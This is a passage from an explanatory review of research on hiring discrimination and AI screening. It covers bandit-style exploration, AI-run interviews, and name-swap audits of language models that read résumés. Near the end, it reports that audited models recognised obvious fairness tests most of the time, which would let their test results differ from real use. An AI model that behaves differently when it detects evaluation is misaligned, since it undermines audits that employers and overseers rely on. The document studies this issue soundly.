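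*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a sampling feedback loop in which members of a group with low acceptance rates become discouraged and stop applying, and the group may eventually disappear from the candidate pool. Automated interviews can also discourage people. Komiyama and Noda add that people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills.

There is less direct evidence for this loop. *GLOVER Dylan*, an Institut Louis Bachelier page summarising the economist's research, reports that after the Charlie Hebdo attacks of 2015, minorities in France searched less for work relative to the majority, and employers searched less for minority candidates for permanent jobs. Job seekers may have expected more discrimination, but the trigger was a terrorist attack, not repeated rejections. An employer can look for this loop by tracking how many people from each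 group apply. Selection rates alone can miss it because they may stay the same while applications fall.

In the other loop, workers perform worse under managers who expect little of them. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets. A computer set the cashiers' shifts, so they couldn't choose their managers. The researchers classed the 28% with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minorities. To measure bias, they gave managers an implicit association test, which measured how quickly managers paired North African names with words for bad employees.

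They then compared how each cashier performed under different managers. When the manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers did worse, relative to the change among other cashiers:

- Their absence rate rose by about one percentage point. The average for all cashiers was 1.6%.
- They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, against an average of 18.5.
- They took 1.2 seconds longer between customers, against an average of 29.

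Minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, which suggests that those managers had spent less time with them. The cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks. The test is a noisy measure of bias, and managers took it an average of 17 months after the period studied.

Overall, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues think the company may have set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants to offset the drop in performance that biased managers caused. They had no data on rejected applicants, so they could not check this.

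A model trained on these cashiers' records would underestimate how well minority applicants could perform, and hiring more of them under the same managers would not correct the error. The employer has to compare how the same workers perform under different managers, and then deal with the managers under whom minority workers perform worse.

### Giving uncertainty a bonus

If the problem is too little data, the employer can collect more by exploring, which means choosing some candidates partly because it is uncertain about them. Exploiting means choosing the candidates with the best estimates. Statisticians call balancing the two a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits").

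A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule. It ranks options by how good they could plausibly be. In the example, the employer adds two standard deviations of uncertainty to each estimate:

score = m + 2√[m(1 − m)/(n + 3)]

Here m is the estimated success rate and n is the number of hires so far. Group A scores 0.50 + 0.05, or 0.55. Group B scores 0.33 + 0.36, or 0.69, so the employer tries group B again.

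If half of the new hires succeed, group B's estimate rises and its bonus shrinks. With 49 successes in 100 hires, its score would be 0.59. If only three of the next ten succeed, its score drops to 0.54, just below group A's, and the employer goes back to group A. A target share would not adjust to hiring results.

A drawback of the rule in this simple form is that it hires only from group B while B has the higher score. If the groups are equally good, that lasts until the employer has hired about as many people from B as from A. A practical system would use more information about each applicant and might explore only when choosing whom to interview.

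### The "Hiring as Exploration" study

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied the rule to the records of a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

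The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. The supervised algorithm estimated the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. The researchers trained it on data from 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and it was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.64. The exploration-based algorithm started with the same estimate and added a bonus for characteristics that were unusual in the training data, including education, work history, race, ethnicity and sex.

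Each algorithm then chose from the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 onwards, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. The researchers updated both algorithms after every 100 applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Female share | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
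| Exploration-based algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The algorithm that used exploration raised the Black share of interviewees from 5% to 16% and the Hispanic share from 4% to 9%, while the supervised algorithm more than halved the Black and Hispanic share. Both appeared to choose much better candidates than the recruiters did.

The exploration-based algorithm also created a new imbalance. Asian people were 58% of applicants but 43% of those it selected. Across all jobs together, their selection rate was about 0.4 times that of Black and Hispanic applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. The recruiters had selected Black and Hispanic applicants at about 0.6 times the rate of white applicants.

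Li and colleagues also ran a version without data on race, ethnicity or sex. The Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate declined slightly. The Asian share rose to 63% and the white share fell to 23%, making the white selection rate about 0.7 times the Asian rate. This version avoids treating two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race, but an employer would still have to measure its effects.

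### Estimating what rejected applicants would have done

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues approached this selective labels problem in three ways.

First, they looked only at people the company had interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters and compared its ratings with those of the supervised algorithm. Among the people only one model rated highly, the company had hired 17–20% of those the supervised algorithm preferred and 5–8% of those the recruiter model preferred. This comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters chose not to interview, who might have been much worse.

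Second, they used interviewed applicants to stand in for similar applicants who weren't interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain profile, each one interviewed counts as 20. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, produced the 32% and 27% in the table. It gives the wrong answer if recruiters chose whom to interview using useful information missing from the data. That seems unlikely to matter much here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not, apart from details such as the name of a university.

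Third, they used the fact that the company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some of whom were far more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the people who got past the strict ones should have done better at interview, but they did not. They then examined borderline applicants, who would get an interview only from a lenient recruiter. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired. Those with high exploration scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be.

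The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the direction of the result more credible. The size of the improvement is less certain, because an applicant's chance of an offer depends on how many posts are open and who else applies. A company that interviewed better applicants might hold fewer interviews or become choosier, so it would not necessarily hire nearly three times as many people.

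A larger limitation is that no company used the algorithms to select anyone, so the study evaluates only the choices they would have made. The researchers could update each algorithm only with people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so it learned more slowly than it would have in use. They saw no clear sign of learning in the 16 months they tested. The real data therefore show that the exploration-based algorithm would have changed who got interviews, but not that it learned anything useful from those choices. It did learn faster than the supervised algorithm in simulations where the researchers steadily raised the quality of one group's applicants.

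The measure of quality is mainly whether the company hired the person, so it reflects any bias among interviewers. Only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings. Among workers with ratings or promotion records, the algorithms' scores tended to predict good results better than the recruiters' preferences did, but that sample is too small and selective to be conclusive.

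### When the results themselves are biased

Exploration depends on unbiased feedback. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) mathematically models hiring when staff prefer people like themselves and people already hired judge later candidates. In the model, a group appears better as its share of past hires grows, although its real quality stays the same.

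Suppose the real value of a typical hire is 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for another, but staff perceive that value multiplied by the group's share of the workforce. With 100 people from the first group and ten from the second, the perceived values are 0.36 and 0.05. Hiring more people from the first group raises its perceived value further. Faw and colleagues proved that the upper-confidence-bound rule can get stuck choosing the group with the lower real value here.

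They found that a simpler method works nearly as well as any method could. The employer hires from each group in turn and stops hiring from a group only once its hires are clearly performing worse. In the example, the second group starts to look better after 170 hires from each. Few employers could wait that long, and hiring by turns would usually be illegal if the groups were defined by race or sex. Using a less subjective measure of performance, such as error rates, is more practical.

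### Temporary targets and random audits

A temporary target also produces data about a group the employer has rarely hired. Li and colleagues cite two studies, Miller (2017) and Whatley (1990), in which firms that temporarily had to hire Black or other minority workers went on hiring more of them afterwards. This fits the theory that employers had underestimated those workers, though they may have continued because they had built new recruitment networks.

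Komiyama and Noda examined the Rooney Rule, under which an employer must interview at least one minority candidate for each post. In their model, the rule ends the underestimation if interviews are informative enough. But it also takes interviews away from stronger majority candidates, even after the employer has learned what it needed to know. In simulations, keeping the rule for 100 hires and then dropping it gave better hires and fairer results than having no rule. However, a laboratory experiment they cite found that the benefits faded if the policy ended before people had changed their beliefs.

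Fixed quotas did badly in the Fortune 500 data. Li and colleagues made the supervised algorithm match the racial mix of each batch of 100 applicants, and its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. The quota required roughly one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch, however strong that batch's candidates were. A quota over a longer period might have done better. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) suggests setting quota levels carefully so that they don't leave places unfilled. It also argues that quotas can improve quality in the long term if interviews and résumés understate what disadvantaged candidates can do.

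A random audit is simpler. The employer uses a lottery to pick a few of the applicants its model would reject, interviews them, and compares their results with the model's predictions. The employer can run the lottery without considering race or sex, which avoids most of the legal problems with targets. Unlike a target or an exploration bonus, the lottery also gives an unbiased sample of the applicants the model would reject.

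However, a lottery is an inefficient way to learn about a small group. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, an employer needs about 100 results. If group B makes up 5% of rejected applicants, 100 audit interviews will include only about five people from group B. An employer that already assigns applicants to recruiters at random can get some of the same information without extra interviews by comparing lenient recruiters with strict ones, as Li and colleagues did.

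### Who bears the risk

An employer that explores loses something whenever it passes over a candidate with a better estimate. The loss is small if the result is an unproductive interview and much larger if it is a failed hire. Benson and Lepage cite a survey estimate that replacing a retail worker costs about ten weeks of that worker's pay. In jobs where mistakes endanger others, an employer should explore through interviews and supervised tests rather than by hiring people it has doubts about.

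Komiyama and Noda point out that a firm pays for its own hiring experiments, but later firms also benefit from what it learns. They propose that the government subsidize hiring from groups about which employers know little, until there is enough data. A large employer that fills the same job hundreds of times keeps more of the benefit of experimenting, so it has less need of a subsidy. The same is true of a vendor that screens applicants for many employers. Without experiments, the vendor's mistakes would exclude the same people from all of those employers.

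Candidates bear risks too. Someone with a stronger record may lose an interview to someone the employer knows less about, and may reasonably object that the employer's chance to learn has nothing to do with merit. The person hired instead may leave a secure job for one that doesn't work out. If individual managers do the exploring, one bad hire may make them reluctant to hire others from the same group, as it did at the US retailer.

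These are good reasons to limit exploration, but refusing to explore also puts candidates at risk. In the first example, the employer rejects every future applicant from group B because three people failed. Setting aside a small, fixed share of interviews for exploration and judging the results across the whole company would reduce that risk while placing a modest burden on everyone else.

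## Comparing screening tools with human recruiters

An employer deciding whether to use a screening tool needs to know how it compares with the process it would replace. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.80. The tool narrows the gap if the employer's recruiters have been passing 50% of men and 30% of women, but widens it if they have been passing 50% of men and 45% of women. However, an employer can be liable for a tool's adverse impact even if its recruiters did worse.

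The comparison has to cover who applies, who passes and who succeeds. A new interview format may put people off before anyone scores them, and the impact ratio won't show this because it leaves out people who withdraw. A tool may also pass more women without choosing well, so the employer needs to know how the people the tool picks do once hired.

### Telling applicants that AI will assess them

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, report two linked experiments. In the first, they advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited all 726 applicants, about three quarters of them men, to a typed online interview with five questions. They told some applicants, chosen at random, that AI software would evaluate their answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would.

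Women finished the interview more often when they expected AI to assess them than when they expected human assessors (about 69% versus 52%), while men finished it less often (about 48% versus 60%). Women's share of completed applications was 29% with AI and 22% with human assessors, though chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.11). Judging from the completion rates, only about 50 women received the AI invitation, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

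A separate survey of 129 US tech workers suggests a reason. Women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI, while men expected about the same from both.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment by some of the same researchers that did not find this effect. They invited 2,535 applicants for tech jobs to record spoken answers, and again varied whether the invitation mentioned AI or human assessors. Mentioning AI lowered women's completion rate by about one percentage point and men's by about three, a difference well within the range of chance. The results of the two experiments may differ because the interview formats differed or because opinions of AI changed between early 2022 and 2024. Employers therefore can't assume that announcing AI assessment will attract women, though in some places, such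 as New York City and Illinois, they may have to announce it.

### Showing assessors an AI score

In their second experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci recruited 507 people who worked in tech, most of whom had taken part in hiring decisions. Each read the interview answers and a short profile of two men and two women from the first experiment, and scored them out of 100. The researchers randomly varied what the assessors saw:

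- With first names on the profiles, men scored 2.9 points higher than women on average.
- With first names and the AI's scores, men scored 1.1 points higher, which was not a significant difference.
- With no names, the averages for men and women differed by only 0.2 points.

Assessors who thought men were generally better at web development scored women 5.6 points lower than men when they had no AI scores, but only 0.6 points lower when they did. Only 8% of all scores were within five points of the AI's, so the assessors didn't simply copy the software.

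The evidence that AI scores closed the gap is weaker than those averages suggest. The 2.9-point gap is statistically significant and the 1.1-point gap is not, but the difference between them is not significant (p = 0.22). The change was significant only at the 90th percentile of scores (p = 0.02). That result is still useful because employers hire from the top of the list.

The result also depends on the tool, which gave men an average score of 30 and women 32. If the tool had marked women down, assessors who trusted it might have done the same. Avery and colleagues (2024) calculated that the tool would need to penalise women by 25% before using it led to fewer women among the very highest scorers than human assessment alone. They assumed that assessors would trust the biased scores just as much.

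Hiding the names removed the gap without any software. An employer whose recruiters mark women down on written applications could try that first, although it won't help once candidates appear in person.

Avery and colleagues then simulated the two effects together. With AI in both stages, women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile of scores rose by 7.7 percentage points. They describe this as a 160% increase, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%. The experiments did not test whether the high scorers were good web developers.

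### Recorded interviews put applicants off

Many employers now use asynchronous interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. To see who would finish one, Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised jobs for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator in the United States. They randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different next steps:

| Next step | Applicants invited | Completed it |
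|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live video interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Compared with clicking a link, the recorded interview reduced the share of people who continued by 53%. But clicking a link takes seconds, and few employers would face that choice. For an employer that already holds live interviews, the relevant drop is from 68% to 40%, or about 41%. That estimate is less precise because few people received a live invitation.

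Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link but only 44% completed a recorded interview. Men and women were about equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to finish a recorded interview. As a result, the remaining pool was about five points more male, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The researchers found no similar pattern by race. Slightly fewer people dropped out of audio interviews than video interviews.

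To find out why, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job advertisements and a hypothetical invitation. People who saw an invitation to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those who saw an invitation to a live interview guessed 21%. The recorded-interview group also rated the process less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). Avery and colleagues suggest that employers should invite fewer people to recorded interviews and make clear that an invitation is selective.

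### A better judge of a smaller pool

The researchers then had each of 1,019 recorded interviews scored by one of four professional recruiters, who watched or listened to the answers, and by a widely used commercial tool, which analysed only the transcripts. The tool's developer had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts.

The tool's favourites included more women and more underrepresented minorities, a category that here consists mainly of Black and Hispanic applicants:

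| | Women | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 41% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 37% | 30% |
| AI's top quarter | 52% | 37% |

A more diverse shortlist can have less equal selection rates. The recruiters' list was closer to the mix of people interviewed. Women's selection rate on it was about 0.84 times men's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. On the AI's list, men's selection rate was about 0.65 times women's, which does not satisfy the rule. An employer would prefer the AI's list if it wanted more women in tech and the recruiters' list if it wanted equal selection rates.

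These figures combine three jobs, and women made up 71% of applicants for the content job but 21% for the programming job. If the tool gave higher scores to applicants for the content job, that alone could have raised women's share of the list. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics halved the gap between men's and women's AI scores.

To test whether the AI's high scorers were better candidates, Avery and colleagues (2026) looked up applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found roughly 80% of them. About 44% of those interviewed had a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a seven percentage point higher chance of a new job, compared with four points for the recruiters' score. In a model that included both scores, the figures were seven points for the AI's score and one for the recruiters', although that difference was not quite significant.

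The AI's scores were also better than the recruiters' at predicting which unemployed applicants would find work. But neither predicted an individual's chances well, since even the AI's scores explained only 2% of the variation in who got a new job.

The recruiters' scores had some weaknesses that the AI's lacked. Their marks for the first answer correlated very closely with their marks for every later one, which suggests that first impressions carried over. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on. However, the sample included only four recruiters, all from one firm.

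Even if a screening tool identifies a larger share of strong candidates than recruiters do, an employer may shortlist fewer of them if more drop out before being assessed. Suppose 40 applicants are strong. If 70% of them complete a live interview, 28 remain, and recruiters who identify 60% of strong candidates shortlist about 17. If only 40% complete a recorded interview, 16 remain, and a tool that identifies 90% of them shortlists about 14.

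A standard audit could also miss the effect on women. If 38% of invited women and 43% of invited men complete the interview, and the tool passes the same share of each, the impact ratio is 1.0 among those scored but 0.88 among everyone invited. In the experiment, the AI's scoring raised women's share of the shortlist by more than the recorded format lowered their share of the pool, but another tool might not offset the drop.

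Employers can have one effect without the other. The tool needs only a transcript, so an employer could hold live interviews and use the tool to score them.

### Letting AI conduct the interview

AI can also conduct live interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions, randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by a human. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

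In an earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) give the rates for everyone assigned to each interviewer:

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.6% | 5.4% |

The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for human interviewers, so better information could plausibly explain the extra offers. Speed may also have helped, because the AI could interview people immediately and these applicants often apply to several companies. The higher share still employed after a month suggests that recruiters were not just lenient towards people the AI had interviewed.

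When applicants had a choice, 78% chose an AI interviewer. They had slightly lower test scores than applicants who chose a person. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected another 7%.

These results combine men and women, so they don't show whether either sex benefited more from the rise in offers. In the trial's follow-up survey, 3.3% of people with an AI interviewer reported sex discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those with a human one. In an interview with Chicago Booth, Jabarian cites this as a sign that the AI avoided some of the biases found in other studies. The survey is too weak to support that conclusion, because only 14% of the applicants who received it completed it, and the comparison is based on 84 people who reported discrimination. Applicants also can't see how an interviewer treated anyone else,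 so they may miss real discrimination or suspect it where there was none.

In a similar trial with a different comparison, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (*Better Together*, 2025) randomly assigned 36,862 applicants for a junior software developer job. About 70% went to a process that began with an AI video interview, and the rest to ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters then chose 35 people from each process for a final interview. The interviewers didn't know which process each candidate had come through. About 54% of the AI group passed, compared with 34% of the résumé group.

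That difference is 19 people against 12. The standard error is 12 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is not statistically significant by the usual test. Only 24% of the people invited to an AI interview completed it, and those willing to spend up to 45 minutes on one may have been more motivated. Their motivation would help the employer, but it wouldn't show that the AI was good at judging skill. Aka and colleagues found little evidence that stronger applicants were more likely to drop out, but when three quarters of all applicants drop out, the employer still loses most of the strong ones.

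The AI-assisted process tended to select younger people with less experience and fewer advanced qualifications. Aka and colleagues present this as reducing bias against people early in their careers. But it could put older applicants at a new disadvantage, and US law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. An employer using such a process should check selection rates by age.

### Recruiters working with an algorithm

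Few employers let software make the whole decision, so the combined performance of recruiters and software often matters most. Cowgill, of Columbia Business School, ran an influential early trial of résumé screening in which an algorithm could override recruiters' decisions. According to Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, candidates the algorithm selected were more likely to progress through recruitment and more productive once hired. Aka and colleagues add that the algorithm was especially reliable when the training data were noisy. Noise can help because inconsistent recruiters sometimes pass candidates they would normally reject, and an algorithm may learn from how those candidates perform that the usual rejections were mistakes.

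In Denmark, the results for women were less favourable to the algorithm. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The database hides names, photos and gender.

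For each method, Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men:

- The algorithm's top recommendations alone had a ratio of 0.70.
- Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves had a ratio of 0.81.
- Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched had a ratio of 0.85.

Recruiters corrected some of the algorithm's imbalance. The people they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found after looking at it had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiters and algorithm is "more than the sum of its parts".

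The evidence for that conclusion is weak because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and the difficulty of the job. The algorithm's recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters looked at them, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter intervened, which could account for much of the 0.04 difference between recruiters who used the list and those who didn't.

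The ratios also compare all women with all men in the database, whatever work they do. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every electrician alike. Among the 20 occupations with the most uneven mix of men and women, the ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85% of job categories, including childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women. The figures do not adjust for differences in qualifications within each occupation, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

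### How far the results carry

The experiments measured different things, and only some of them measured differences between groups:

| Study and setting | Comparison | Group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery and colleagues (2024), US web developer job | Human or AI assessor announced | Women and men | Completed application | Women 52% → 69%; men 60% → 48% |
| Same study, tech assessors | Without or with AI scores | Women and men | Average score | Men's lead 2.9 → 1.1 points |
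| Avery and colleagues (2026), three US tech jobs | Confirming interest or recorded interview | All applicants | Continued | 85% → 40%, with a larger fall for women |
| Same study | Recruiters' or AI's scores | Women | Share of top quarter | 37% → 52% |
| Same study | Recruiters' or AI's scores | Underrepresented minorities | Share of top quarter | 30% → 37% |
| Jabarian and Henkel, Philippine customer service jobs | Human or AI interviewer | All applicants | Job offer | 8.7% → 9.7% |
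| Same study | Human or AI interviewer | Survey respondents | Reported sex discrimination | 6.0% → 3.3% |
| Aka and colleagues, junior developer job | Résumé screening or AI interview | Finalists | Passed final interview | 34% → 54% |
| Kaya and Bogers, Danish job portal | Recruiters without or with recommendations | Women relative to men | Rate of contact | 0.81 → 0.85 |

Most of the randomised evidence on women comes from US tech jobs, where women may have particular reason to expect bias from recruiters. The survey by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that women outside tech also expected more bias from people than from AI, but the researchers didn't test whether those women would behave differently when applying. The largest trial covered call-centre work, where speaking well is part of the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that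 conversational tools may reward a communication style that has nothing to do with job performance. That risk would be greater in a job such as programming.

Each study also tested one vendor's product or one company's system. The AI chose more women than recruiters did in one American study and fewer in the Danish one. In "Hiring as Exploration", two algorithms built from the same company's records moved the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees in opposite directions. There is no general answer to whether software is fairer than recruiters. A good result for one product is weak evidence about another, and may not even hold for the same product in a different job, as the pymetrics data showed.

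Some of the researchers have ties to the companies involved. Two researchers on the AI-interview trial work for micro1, which makes the interview software, and Kaya works for Jobindex. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the trial ended. These ties make outside replication more valuable, though they don't invalidate the results.

### Are later careers a fair test?

Judging a tool by candidates' later careers is also a problem because those careers depend on whom other employers hire. If those employers discriminate, a tool could predict careers well because it has the same biases.

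Discrimination by future employers against women and minorities is unlikely to explain why the AI predicted better than recruiters in the 2026 study by Avery and colleagues. The AI gave those groups higher scores than recruiters did, so such discrimination would have made its predictions look worse. Other traits that both the AI and employers favor could still have helped its predictions. For example, polished English or a confident story about meeting a difficult goal might raise an applicant's AI score and appeal to a future employer without making the applicant better at the job.

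The measure is crude in other ways too. An applicant who stayed in a good job counted as less successful than one who moved to a worse job. The researchers also measured seniority by each person's latest job title, which some may have held before the interview.

Avery and colleagues found that the AI's scores predicted career outcomes about equally strongly for men and women, and for minority and other applicants. But this doesn't show that men and women with the same score were equally likely to succeed. If 60% of men and 50% of women with a certain score found work within a year, the tool might be overrating the women or employers might be discriminating against them, and career data alone wouldn't show which.

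Retention has a similar weakness because it depends partly on how managers treat the people they hire, as the French cashiers' performance did. A better test would be to compare the tool's scores with the grades experts give work samples without knowing who produced them.

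## Checking language models that read résumés

An employer can also use a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, to read résumés. These models learned from large amounts of text, not from one employer's hiring records, so there is no label to inspect. Few employers can see how the model works inside, so most can learn how it treats different groups only by testing it.

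### How the screening and the audit work

The simplest way to screen résumés with a language model is to send it a job description, one or more résumés and an instruction. The model may answer yes or no, give a score out of 100 or rank several candidates. Another method uses an embedding model, which turns each document into a long list of numbers. Software then ranks résumés by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely a résumé's numbers match those of the job description.

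Researchers audit such a model by adapting the correspondence study. They make two copies of a résumé, change only the name and compare the model's answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies in the United States, with a distinctively Black name on one profile and a distinctively white name on the other. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

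Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. If the model passes only the white candidate in b pairs and only the Black candidate in c pairs, out of n pairs altogether, the gap in pass rates is (b − c)/n. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. White candidates' pass rate was therefore higher by 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

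χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance.

The two résumés in each pair differ only in the name, so the name must have caused the gap. But the audit doesn't predict adverse impact among real applicants. A model that rejected everyone with a career break would pass, because both copies of a résumé contain the same break, yet it would still reject more women than men. The audit also can't show whether the model picks people who do the job well.

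### Why two well-known audits disagree

For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned experience, education, skills and names at random, so gender and racial groups were equally qualified on average. They then had five models score each résumé out of 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men, according to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

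In an earlier version of their paper, released in 2024, An and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Such small differences matter only near a cut-off. If the employer interviewed everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely than white men to get an interview, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.92, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

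Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a preference for white and male names when three embedding models matched 554 résumés to 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it, then tested whether each group had an equal share. White names had a significant advantage in 85% of tests and Black names in 9%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 52% and women's in 11%. These percentages count significant gaps and don't measure their size.

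The studies agree about Black men, who did worst in both. Several differences could explain the rest:

- An and colleagues asked chat models for a judgement, and they suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias may have overcompensated. Wilson and Caliskan measured the similarity of texts, which involves no judgement about whom to hire.
- Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. The original result may therefore owe more to how familiar the names were than to race.
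- The amount of other information matters. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and job title, the share of tests with a significant gender gap rose from 63% to 85%.

Tests of the same model can give opposite results. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in the study by An and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues found that it passed men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. The teams used different résumés and prompts, with one asking for a score and the other for a yes or no. They may also have used different releases of the model.

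### What has changed in newer models

The audit by Gao and colleagues included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and it was the only model that significantly favoured white or male names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations, but one model is weak evidence about the earlier generation.

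In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved and ranked applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

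| Audit | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Five chat models | Score out of 100 | Women higher; Black men lower in most models |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Similarity to job description | White and male names usually ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | One from 2023 | Yes or no | White and male names ahead |
| Same audit | 13 from 2024 to 2026 | Yes or no | Black and female names ahead, or no gap |
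| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five in use in 2026 | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No significant gap |

The earlier preference for white names has not reappeared in newer chat models, and the later preference for women and Black candidates looks small or absent in some of the latest models. The penalty for Black men is harder to rule out, because the main results of both 2026 audits combine Black men with Black women. Wilson and Caliskan's findings still stand for the embedding models they tested, since audits of chat models provide little evidence about tools that rank résumés by similarity.

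Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as proof of fairness. They used only 12 basic résumés, short prompts and no signal of race or gender except names. The models also recognised obvious tests. When asked the purpose of a request to rank four copies of one application under different names, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates varied in quality. They ranked the four copies equal every time, but they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just reflect the otherwise identical text.

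### Other clues and other decisions

A résumé can contain clues to a candidate's gender besides the name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases. They asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate each candidate's salary. All five gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average.

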